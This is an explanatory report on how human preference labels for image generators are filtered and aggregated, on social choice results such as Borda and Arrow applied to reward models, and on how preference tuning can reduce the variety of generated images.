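*HPSv3++* explains that the developers discarded human labels from the successor dataset, HPDv3++, when a general vision-language model and the older HPSv3 both disagreed with them. The raters had compared pairs of pictures from a single generator, Qwen-Image, judging prompt-following and aesthetic quality separately. The filtering cut the aesthetic comparisons from about 164,000 to 117,000 and the prompt-following comparisons from about 145,000 to 95,000.

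The rule removed 29% of the aesthetic labels and 34% of the others, although the developers call it conservative and say that it removes obvious errors. Two models guessing independently at random would both contradict the human on 25% of pairs, so these figures don't show that the raters made that many mistakes. One of the two models was also trained on comparisons that had already passed a consensus filter, so it would tend to reject sincere but unusual choices.

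The test pairs also come from the surviving labels, so the reward model's agreement with held-out labels, given earlier, measures how well it predicts human choices that other models had already screened.

### Screening raters for aesthetic sensitivity

Baidu's ERNIE Team screens for taste more openly. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an aesthetic calibration test that every rater must pass. The team found that aesthetic sensitivity differs considerably between people and concluded that training alone can't reliably improve it, so it selects raters instead of teaching them. For its public benchmark of 1,000 images, it recruited people with backgrounds in fine art, design and photography, many of them from Chinese art schools and universities. Their only criterion was which picture they thought looked more pleasing.

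Giving raters a calibration test makes sense if aesthetic sensitivity is a skill, like hearing whether a note is flat. But the test needs right answers, and those have to come from somebody's taste. There is little evidence that experts agree on such answers, as Specker and colleagues' study of art history students showed.

After the screening, the team treats disagreement more carefully. It ranks images by a Swiss-system tournament, in which each round pairs images with similar records so far. When several raters shared one tournament, their different standards made the results inconsistent, even though they had all passed the same test. Each rater therefore completes a whole tournament alone, and the team combines the labels afterwards.

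Their judgements have a large effect on the generator, because the team trained an aesthetic model on labels of this kind and used its scores to decide how often each image appeared in the generator's basic training. On the benchmark, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the raters' labels, compared with 0.29 for the widely used LAION predictor. Some of that advantage probably comes from a better model, but some must come from the choice of raters, because the team screened the benchmark's raters by the same procedure.

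### The LAION aesthetic predictor

LAION is a non-profit that publishes open datasets. Its aesthetic predictor selected the images used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, and researchers still use it to grade generated images. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced the predictor's training data to three sources.

| Dataset | Images | Where the images came from | Who rated them | Median ratings per image |
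|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | An online photography contest | Members of the contest site | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | AI generators | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | The web | 18 volunteers | 1 |

The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the Simulacra ratings. Most images in the second and third datasets have only one rating, so any disagreement about them went unrecorded. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and used each dataset once because that best suited his "subjective taste".

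AVA preserves dissent by including the whole distribution of votes for each photograph. Its creators found that the most divisive photographs tended to be unconventional, for example in their photographic technique. The LAION predictor learned only the averages, which hide the difference between a divisive photograph and an ordinary one. The votes also measured how well a photograph did in a themed contest, and photographs in contests on themes such as fear received lower scores. Taylor and colleagues point out that the predictor may have learned to treat an unpleasant mood as poor quality.

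#### What the predictor rates highly

To see what this training produced, Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. These were 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs and four other works. None came from the museum's Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman departments, or from its department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

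The images that passed make up 0.07% of the total. Only about 0.05% of the 1.2 billion images in LAION's own aesthetic collection reach 6.5, which makes the small number of passes less surprising. The number is also less informative than which works passed.

Culture is only one possible reason for the pattern. Taylor and colleagues caution that the predictor may score flat, figurative pictures higher than photographs of physical objects, and the departments with no high scores hold many objects. Their other counts support this caution, since none of the 7,260 images of arms and armour or the 2,498 images of musical instruments reached 6.5. The museum data can't show whether a Greek vase scores poorly because it is a photographed object or because the predictor is biased against Greek art.

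Style is easier to test because Taylor and colleagues also scored 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia. Of the realist works, 5.9% scored at least 6.5, compared with 0.5% of the cubist works and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of cityscapes, and to 1 of 762 by Picasso. A collection filtered at 6.5 would contain no abstract paintings, although 28% of LAPIS raters leaned towards abstract works.

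The filter also affects who appears in the training pictures. In LAION's collection, images with captions that mention women were more likely than chance to score at least 6.5, while images with captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. This comparison is based on caption words, so it doesn't establish what in the images caused the difference.

Other developers have complained about the same predictor for different reasons. Ma and colleagues found that its scores strongly favoured oil paintings, while the ERNIE Team objected to its high scores for AI-generated images, anime and casual snapshots. Each group judged the predictor against its own idea of a good picture, then trained a replacement on labels from its own raters. The replacements may well suit their purposes better, but they still reflect the taste of a selected group.

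General multimodal models also raise the question of whose judgements they reflect, particularly now that developers use them to veto human labels. *AesBiasBench* (Kun Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for studying this. According to Taylor and colleagues, it treats aesthetic bias as a model's tendency to reflect one demographic group's values more than another's, and it covers age, gender and education. Even a close match to a group would be weak evidence that a model fits the individuals in it, because sex and age explain little of individual taste.

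### Disagreement that a better question removes

The best argument for filtering is that some disagreement isn't about taste. For *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had six people with postgraduate training in computer vision or machine learning judge the same images in different ways. The images came from three generators given 30 prompts that often cause visible defects.

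Raters often disagreed when they scored images on a five-point scale for realism and freedom from defects. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.39. For 62% of the images, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. The same people then marked the defects with a digital brush, and when Eldesokey and colleagues used the marked share of each image as its score, alpha rose to 0.82. The raters had largely seen the same defects but converted them into numbers differently.

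Extreme disagreement fell to zero, but that is weaker evidence. In a later comparison of four generators, the marked areas averaged less than 1% of the picture, so two raters would seldom be far apart on a scale from none of the picture to all of it. The brush also measures something different from the rating. A deformed eye covers few pixels but can ruin a portrait for one viewer and hardly bother another. Brush marks show where the defect is but not how much it matters, which may depend partly on taste.

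Better questions helped with other tasks too. When raters checked lettering, asking whether the whole text was correct gave an alpha of 0.63, while checking it word by word gave 0.89. For landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, raters answered "unsure" 63% of the time. Showing them three reference images reduced this to 2.5%. These raters lacked information, and supplying it was better than discarding their answers as noise.

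Raters can check the answers to all these questions, at least roughly. For overall aesthetic quality, Eldesokey and colleagues kept the ordinary rating scale.

The form of the question matters for aesthetic judgements too. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts, five for each of three types of Chinese painting, to judge 150 works both by rating them and by comparing pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when they compared works (Kendall's W of 0.795) than when they rated them (0.697). With five experts, these values correspond to average rank correlations between two experts of about 0.74 and 0.62.

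The same experts judged the same paintings, so differences between experts or paintings can't explain the gain. It also persisted when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. It tended to be largest for subjective qualities such as artistic conception, so some apparent differences in taste on a rating scale are differences in how people use numbers. The remaining disagreement is harder to explain that way, because a comparison requires no numbers.

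### Agreement depends on the pair

Studies often report high agreement as proof of reliable raters, but it also depends on how different the pictures are. The Bradley-Terry formula makes the size of the effect clear. If a share p of raters chooses picture A, two raters picked at random make the same choice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

When two pictures have equal scores, p is 0.5 and the raters agree half the time. A score gap of 1 gives p = 0.73 and 61% agreement, and a gap of 3 gives p = 0.95 and 91% agreement. The same raters, with the same tastes, could produce all three agreement rates.

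HPDv3 includes pictures of very different quality. On HPSv3's scale, the average scores of 11 generators range from −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for Kolors, a newer model. Almost any group of raters will agree nearly unanimously when comparing a crude picture with a polished one. HPDv3++ takes both pictures in a comparison from the same strong generator, so the choice should depend more on taste.

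Raters in recent evaluations often agree on pairs that differ in obvious ways. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models invent visual ideas, rendered the ideas as images, and asked three people to judge each of 160 pairs. All three agreed on 73.8% of the pairs, which means two raters agreed about 82% of the time on average. The two images in a pair showed different ideas for the same brief, so raters could judge by much more than colour or finish.

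In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a generator with a version retrained to get counts, colours and positions right. On 160 ordinary prompts, raters agreed 83.8% of the time and preferred the retrained version in 71.6% of cases. People with very different tastes can still make the same choice if one picture has the requested three apples and the other has two.

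These studies used different raters and instructions, so they don't isolate the effect of the gap between pictures. Zhao and colleagues come closer. Their experts sorted paintings into high, medium and low tiers through discussion. Rankings based on comparisons then correctly separated sets of three paintings, one from each tier, 92% of the time. Across all pairs of paintings, an individual expert's ranking matched the group's 79% of the time. The two measures aren't the same, but the results fit the expectation that agreement is higher when the gap is wider.

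A filter that keeps only high-agreement pairs favours those with an obvious winner. It removes many close calls, along with pairs that divide people strongly. Those are the pairs from which a model could learn how tastes differ.

### Telling taste from noise

A split vote alone can't show whether the minority made a mistake. In the earlier example, the 73 votes out of 100 for picture A could come from people who all slightly prefer A or from two groups with fixed, opposite preferences. In both cases, two different raters agree 61% of the time.

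Asking each person the same question twice helps distinguish random choices from fixed preferences. If everyone has the same 73% chance of choosing A, a person's second choice matches their first 61% of the time, no more often than it matches a stranger's. If people have fixed preferences, it matches every time. Private taste shows up as the difference between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with one another. Brielmann and Pelli's repeated beauty ratings show a large difference.

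Raters should see the repeated pair days or weeks later, with the pictures' positions swapped, so that memory or a habit of clicking on the left isn't mistaken for taste. Consistent answers can still come from inattention. A rater who never looks at hands, for example, will keep choosing the portrait with six fingers. Some pairs should therefore have a factual answer, such as which picture contains three apples, to show whether the rater is paying attention and has understood the task.

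Stable subgroups provide a second kind of evidence. Researchers can group raters by their choices on half of the pairs and check whether the groups still differ on the other half. They should compare the result with randomly formed groups, because dividing raters by noisy data will always produce apparent differences in the half used to divide them. A real difference would mean that the dissenters share a taste. Finding no difference would prove much less, because tastes may form a continuous range instead of separate groups, as in Higashi's art data, and some people may have a stable taste that nobody else in the sample shares.

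In the most demanding test, researchers hide some of one rater's choices, fit a model to the rest, and check whether it predicts the hidden choices better than the majority's preference does. They should report the result separately for pairs on which that rater disagreed with the majority, because otherwise the easy pairs will dominate the score. Noise can't be predicted from a rater's other choices, so success is good evidence of taste. In a test of this kind, personal weights improved Higashi's predictions for the LAPIS raters. Failure is ambiguous, because the model may have too few choices to learn from or may lack the visual features that matter to that rater.

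All three tests require records that identify each rater, and the first also requires repeated questions. AVA's vote counts show that people disagreed about a photograph, but not whether the same people dissented on the next one. ERNIE's separate tournaments are more suitable because each produces one person's full set of choices.

The tests also need to come before any filter based on taste. An entry test of factual questions could exclude careless raters and still admit people with unusual preferences. A test like HPDv3's excludes some of those people at the start, so researchers have none of their choices to examine.

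## What happens when divided tastes are averaged?

A dataset can keep every dissenting vote and the dissent can still disappear later, because a population-level reward model gives each picture a single score. Aggregation is any rule that turns many people's judgements into one ranking, score or decision, and different rules can pick different winners from the same judgements. Suppose a hundred people rate three pictures from 1 to 9:

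| Picture | Rating from 60 people | Rating from 40 people | Mean rating | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 120 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 4.2 | 80 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 100 |

C has the highest mean rating, though it is nobody's favourite. A wins a majority vote, beating both B and C by 60 votes to 40. A also wins under the Borda count, which gives a picture 2 points for each first-place ranking, 1 for each second and none for each third. If each person could have their own favourite instead, the average rating would be 9.

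Unlike the other two rules, the mean depends on how much people like each picture. Replacing C with A raises the rating by 3 points for each of 60 people and lowers it by 5 points for each of 40, a net loss of 20 points. Majority voting and the Borda count depend only on the order in which each person ranks the pictures, so A would still win if everyone rated C at 2, or at 8.

### Reward models and the Borda count

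Developers who fit the Bradley-Terry formula to many people's votes are in effect choosing an aggregation rule, though they seldom do so explicitly. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank outputs in the same order as the Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs, and in most preference datasets it includes the rater's identity.

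Their version of the Borda count scores each output by its average chance of winning against the others. A wins 60% of votes against each rival, so it averages 60%. C wins 40% against A and 60% against B, so it averages 50%. B wins 40% against each rival, so it averages 40%. These averages rank the outputs A, C, B, the same order as the points do.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each output any score. Training adjusts A's score until a small change in either direction no longer reduces the error. With the Bradley-Terry formula, this happens when A's total predicted wins against all opponents equal its actual wins. Raising an output's score always raises its predicted wins, so an output with more actual wins must end up with a higher score.

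In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. The formula then predicts that A beats C 57% of the time and B 63% of the time. The true figure is 60% in both cases, so each prediction is wrong, though their average is correct. No set of scores can match all three vote shares, because if A leads C and C leads B, A's predicted lead over B must be larger than either of those leads.

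The mathematics is older than its use in AI. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the key identity back to Zermelo, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) credits work from 2009 with the link to Borda. The result is therefore secure, but it is less certain how closely real reward models follow it, because they must also score pictures that nobody has compared, and changing the score for one picture changes the scores for others.

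Averaging divided tastes can produce a reward model that ranks one picture above another even when every rater prefers the second. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) examines this failure in models that add up fixed features of an output, each with a learned weight. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the features that matter in most of them can override a unanimous preference on one pair. Developers often train the features as well as the weights, so the paper's result can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice.

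Developers can also change the rule by replacing each split vote with the majority's verdict before training begins. The model then learns to rank outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, C wins one and B wins none.

An experiment with language models suggests that such choices matter. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tuned models on people's ratings of how toxic responses were. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using majority votes. But some of that difference may come from having more training labels, since there were 5,475 ratings of only 1,761 responses. Toxicity is also not a matter of taste in the way that colour or mood is.

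### What the votes leave out

The same votes could come from ratings that give any of the three pictures the highest average. In the original ratings, C has the highest average. If everyone had rated C at 2 instead of 6, A would have the highest, at 5.8. If instead the 60 people who prefer A had rated A at 7, C at 6 and B at 5, B would have the highest, at 6.6.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the average ratings from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. They also showed how the Borda count departs from the average. The Borda count depends on where a picture comes in each person's ranking, so it gives less weight to extreme likes and dislikes. That might keep a few people with intense feelings from outweighing the majority, but it can also leave a minority who care a great deal with little influence.

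The two orders agree if each person's liking for a picture differs from the average by a random amount that is independent across pictures and has a distribution with the same spread and shape for every picture. This condition is fairly natural, but it means that no picture can be more divisive than another. Pombo and colleagues' divisive tacos and lukewarm bookshop break it.

Inconsistent raters can help, because their votes carry some information about strength of feeling. Suppose people choose between two pictures by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to their own ratings, so they make more mistakes when they like the two about equally. The 60 people who rate A at 9 and C at 6 will sometimes choose C. The 40 who rate C at 6 and A at 1 will choose A less often than that, because the gap between their ratings is wider. If people choose a picture they rate 9 over one they rate 6 less than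 about 80% of the time, C, which has the highest mean rating, also gets the highest Borda count. If they are more consistent than that, A gets the highest count.

### How tuning amplifies a majority

A divided vote leads to a small difference in reward model scores, but preference tuning can turn that small difference into a large one in what the generator produces. When 100 people choose between A and B and 60 choose A, the Bradley-Terry formula puts A's score ln(60/40) = 0.405 above B's.

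What tuning does with this lead depends on b, the strength of the penalty for leaving the original model (β in the tuning objective given earlier). The best possible result under that objective gives each picture a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(r/b)

where r is the picture's score. At this point, shifting a little more probability from B to A would cost exactly as much in extra penalty as it gained in reward. If the original model produced A and B equally often, the odds of A against B become exp(0.405/b), or 1.5 to the power 1/b.

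With b = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the tuned model keeps the 60:40 split. With b = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model produces the majority's picture 98.3% of the time. The same calculation for other splits gives:

| Votes for the more popular picture | Share of outputs at b = 1 | At b = 0.1 | At b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
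| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A weaker penalty lets the model move further from the original, so even a small lead in score produces a large shift. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved a general form of this result and report that developers of language models typically set b between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, what a narrow majority prefers can make up almost all the output.

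The exact percentages don't transfer directly to image generators. The effect of b depends on the scale of the rewards, and some developers rescale them. The formula also assumes that tuning reaches the optimum, but tuning may stop long before that. Ban and colleagues, for example, ran at most 150 rounds.

The original model's own leanings also matter, because they multiply the effect of the votes. If it already produced A 99% of the time, then even b = 1 would leave B with only 0.7% of outputs, although 40% of people prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments with two language models. If the original model had favoured B just as strongly, A would get only 1.5% of outputs, although most people prefer it. Matching a 60:40 split therefore requires an even starting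 point as well as the right penalty.

### Arrow's theorem

The Borda count also depends on which other pictures are compared. Adding a slightly blurred copy of C, which everyone ranks just below the original, makes the four places worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. C now gets 200 points, A 180, B 120 and the blurred copy 100, so C overtakes A even though nobody has changed their mind about the two. Adding two blurred copies of B to the original three pictures would instead make B the winner, with 280 points to A's 240 and C's 220.

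*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that adding near-copies of an output can change the scores that standard preference learning assigns. This matters in practice because generators often produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours, so that a cluster of near-copies counts for little more than a single output. Someone still has to decide what counts as a near-copy, and viewers may disagree about whether two portraits that differ only in colour are interchangeable.

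Adding any picture that everyone ranks just below C has the same effect, even if it isn't a copy of C. Including more pictures in the comparison can therefore favour one that everyone finds acceptable over one that many love and others hate. Critics of the Borda count have long complained that it rewards blandness in this way. Finding out whether tuned image generators actually become blander would require measurement.

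The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule for combining people's rankings could avoid such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions he arrived at:

- The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a common ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
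- If everyone prefers one option to another, the common ranking does too.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.
- The common order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

No rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options and at least two people. The Borda count breaks the fifth condition, as in the example of the blurred copies. Majority voting breaks the second for some groups. For example, if three people rank the pictures ABC, BCA and CAB, each picture loses to another by two votes to one.

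*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to preference tuning and concludes that any voting rule that satisfies the other conditions must give one person all the authority. That is correct, but developers can give up the independence condition instead. Scores then depend partly on which pictures happened to be compared, which is a flaw, but a much smaller one than letting a single rater decide everything.

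Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that combine people's rankings into one ranking for everybody. A system that gives each person their own favourite needs no common ranking, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Ratings offer another way out because they contain more information than a ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to a large literature on combining grades, approvals and other richer judgements. For instance, adding a blurred copy of C doesn't change A's mean rating, as long as people don't change their ratings of A. But the mean is only meaningful if one person's 9 represents about as much enjoyment as another's. Arrow doubted that such comparisons made sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen replied that they may be justified, and even necessary, when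 a planner judges what would be best for a group. An image developer is in much the same position as Sen's planner, but must deal with raters who use scales differently.

Cycles also disappear if tastes have enough structure. Suppose pictures lie along a line from muted to vivid colour, and each person likes a picture less the further it is from their ideal. Majority voting then gives a consistent order. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, uses this result, due to Duncan Black, to explain why Condorcet's cycle needs a different pattern of preferences. A, C and B fit Black's pattern, with C in the middle. Higashi's art raters may come fairly close to it because they differed mainly in how much they preferred figurative to abstract work, although other qualities also affected their ratings.

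Preference data also differ from elections in that each rater sees only a few pairs, and the model must then score pictures that didn't exist when people voted. For reasons like these, Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that established results about voting need adjusting before they apply to preference learning.

### How much enjoyment can aggregation lose?

Arrow's theorem shows that every ranking rule has some flaw, but not how serious the flaw is. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a method falls short by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility the method delivers. Utility here is how much a person likes an output, on a scale from 0 to 1. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible populations, so a method with a distortion of 1 would always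 achieve the best average utility.

For the three pictures, the loss is small. Converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 gives C an average of 0.625 and A an average of 0.6, so choosing A produces a ratio of 1.04. Other populations can fare much worse. Let k measure how consistently people choose what they prefer, with choices following the Bradley-Terry formula on k times the difference in utility. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

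(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k))/(1 − exp(−k))

If people choose the worst possible output over the best in 1% of comparisons, k is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. The best output would then be at most 2.34 times as good for the average person as the one the method picks.

The limit arises because votes can fail to show how much a minority loves a picture. Suppose 19% of people value one picture at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 81% value that picture at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With k at 4.6, the minority nearly always votes for its favourite, but the majority votes against it only about 61% of the time because its preference is weak. The favourite and every other picture therefore each win about half their comparisons, even though the favourite's average utility is 0.19 and the others' is about 0.08.

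The Borda count has a weaker guarantee. At the same consistency, Gölz and colleagues' results put its distortion between 2.34 and 5.5. They also found that standard preference tuning can do far worse when a penalty keeps the generator close to its original outputs. This can happen if raters mostly compare pictures against a type that the generator rarely makes. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but may be wrong about the pictures the generator has to choose between. Datasets such as HPDv3, which pool images from many generators, could have this problem. However, the very large losses come from specially constructed cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion gets when the comparison pairs come from the generator itself.

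A method called Nash learning reaches the best possible guarantee of 2.34 for average enjoyment. It searches for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat in a vote, rather than scoring each output. When the votes form a cycle, it spreads its choices over several pictures. In the A, B and C example, though, it picks A every time because A beats both rivals, and 40 people still get a picture they rate 1.

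Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested this concern in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and measured how well different methods served six overlapping groups, such as people of a certain age or level of coffee expertise. They scored each method against the best fixed mix of coffees for each group, with a ratio of 1 matching that mix and higher ratios being worse. For the worst-served group, Nash learning for the whole population had an average ratio of 1.28, compared with 1.12 for handing out coffees at random and 1.08 for a method that took account of group membership.

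Learning from everyone's votes raised average enjoyment but left several groups worse off than coffee chosen at random did. Brodkey and colleagues chose some of the groups because their preferences differed from the average, so these figures don't describe typical groups. The gains also depend on how similar the tastes within a group are. If everyone in a group has the same favourite, the method's loss for that group can shrink almost to nothing. Sex and age explain little of people's taste in pictures, so groups based on them would probably gain less than groups based on people's past choices.

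### When a compromise is best

Sometimes a single picture has to serve everyone. A hospital commissioning a mural can't show A to 60 patients and B to the other 40. C has the highest mean rating, and nobody rates it below 6, whereas A leaves 40 people looking at something they dislike. A rule that gives extra weight to the worst-off would favour C even more strongly. One such rule, Nash welfare, multiplies people's ratings together instead of adding them. This ranks the pictures by their geometric means, which are 6.0 for C, 3.7 for A and 2.4 for B.

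Choosing a compromise deliberately requires better data than most preference datasets contain, because an even split can come from either indifference or strong opposing tastes. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions about how people choose, two comparisons from each rater can be enough to tell these apart, provided the data show which comparisons came from the same person.

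Averaging also works well where taste is largely shared. If nearly everyone prefers the same faces or landscapes, the picture with the highest average will be close to most people's favourite, and pooling votes cancels out individual slips. Amplifying the majority is then useful. Suppose raters choosing between a normal hand and a six-fingered one carelessly pick the six-fingered hand 20% of the time. A generator that reproduced this split would draw the wrong hand one time in five, while one tuned with b = 0.1 would almost never do so.

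Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about text. In one widely used preference dataset, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of this may be noise. When they changed the tuning objective to preserve more variety, their models did best with a setting between the standard one and full proportionality. This supports amplifying majority preferences somewhat, but the right amount depends on how much of the disagreement is noise rather than taste.

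A compromise can even be best for a single user if the system knows nothing about them. Showing picture C to a random member of the hundred gives a rating of 6, compared with an average of 5.8 for A. Showing A 60% of the time and B 40% would match the share of people who prefer each, but the average rating would fall to 5.16 because people would often get the picture meant for the other group. C loses its advantage if the system can tell which group a user belongs to, or can show both A and B and let the user choose.

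## Does tuning to common taste make generated images more alike?

In theory, preference tuning can let the taste of a narrow majority determine almost all of a generator's output. Experiments on image generators partly support this. Heavy tuning on a popular reward model can make pictures less varied, and it can cause a generator to produce conventionally pretty pictures even when users ask for something else. There is much less evidence that tuning makes different companies' models, or their users' work, more alike.

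Homogenisation, a fall in the variety of outputs, can mean four things. Given the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk", one model might return an orange sunset every time. It might return the orange sunset even when the prompt asks for fog and film grain. Rival companies' models might all return much the same sunset. Illustrators who use the models might produce lighthouses that are more alike than those they would have drawn unaided. Each can happen without the others. For example, two models could each repeat a single picture, and the two pictures could look nothing alike.

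### Variety within one model

A mode is a kind of output that a model produces often. In mode collapse, a model loses most of the kinds it could once produce. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "preference mode collapse" for cases caused by tuning to a reward model. They compared FLUX.1 Dev, an open generator from Black Forest Labs, with versions of it tuned by four methods on HPS-v2.1, a predecessor of HPSv3. All the versions share the same basic training, so differences from the original model come from the tuning.

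Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, divided equally among faces, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tone. Each prompt names an attribute, such as black and white, and software measures how much the pictures differ. In the table, a lower face score means more varied faces, while higher scores in the last three columns mean more variety.

| Version | HPS-v2.1 reward | Faces | Styles | Layouts | Tone |
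|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev (start) | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety, with its style score falling by three quarters and its tone score by more than half. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people.

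Chen and colleagues' D²-Align raised the reward and kept or increased variety on all four measures. It builds on their observation that HPS-v2.1 overrates smooth, glossy pictures, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt before scoring lowers those scores. HPS-v2.1 converts the prompt and the picture into lists of numbers and scores how well the lists match. D²-Align first searches for a shift in the prompt's numbers that gives the untuned generator's pictures the highest scores, then tunes the generator with that shift in place. Presumably gloss then raises the score less, because the generator's ordinary pictures already score well. SRPO also increased variety on three measures, but its reward fell below the starting model's, so it is weaker evidence that tuning can raise reward without reducing variety.

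These results concern prompts that ask for different things. A poor score means that a generator doesn't keep those requests distinct, which is close to overriding them. The score doesn't directly measure how much images from one bare prompt would vary. FLUX.1 Dev had also probably received some aesthetic tuning already, so the table measures the effect of additional tuning.

Other work addresses variety for a single prompt. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) surveys tuning methods that, like the one Ban and colleagues used, score a group of pictures for each prompt. It attributes collapse to the reward models' own leanings towards certain styles, compositions and colours, which repeated tuning exaggerates. One remedy, DiverseGRPO, sorts the group into clusters of similar pictures and adds a bonus for belonging to a small cluster:

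adjusted reward = reward + λ / (number of pictures in the cluster)

This raised the Vendi score, a measure of the effective number of different outputs, by 13% to 18% at equal quality.

The bonus keeps some variety, but the resulting mix doesn't match the spread of people's tastes. Suppose a group of 24 lighthouse pictures has some orange and some grey, and the orange ones score 0.405 higher, the gap that a 60:40 vote produces. With λ at 1, the bonus cancels that lead only when about 2 of the 24 pictures are grey. With λ at 4, it cancels the lead when about 6 are grey. The share of grey pictures therefore depends on the λ the developer chooses, even though grey gets 40% of the vote in both cases.

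### Requests for unattractive pictures

Artists sometimes want harsh light, clashing colours or a blurred subject. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether image generators produce these when asked. They took 300 captions from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and 12 aesthetic qualities from the labelling guide of a reward model called VisionReward. For each caption, they picked two to four qualities at random and had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, rewrite the caption to ask for what the guide describes as bad for those qualities.

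Ten generators each made one picture from every original caption and one from every rewritten caption. Qwen3-VL judged which picture in each pair fitted the rewritten caption better. Qwen3-VL had also written those captions, so its judgments needed an outside check, and they agreed with human ratings at a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Guo and colleagues also measured how far the HPSv3 score fell from a picture generated with the original caption to one generated with a caption rewritten to include unattractive qualities. HPSv3 scored both pictures against the original caption, so a larger fall suggests that the generator followed the rewritten caption more closely.

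| Generator | Aim of the tuning | Fall in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Starting model for the next two | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | General aesthetics and match to the prompt | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 2.8 |
| Flux Krea | One team's taste | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Base model | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | General aesthetics | 4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting model for the next two | 5.2 |
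| SD3.5M-GenEval | Following prompts | 4.9 |
| SD3.5M-PickScore | General aesthetics | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | Not public | 9.4 |

The two tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium make the cleanest comparison because they share a starting model and a tuning method, Flow-GRPO, but differ in the reward. Tuning for prompt-following barely changed the fall in score, while tuning on PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices, cut the fall by nearly half. This suggests that the smaller fall came from the aesthetic reward rather than from tuning in general.

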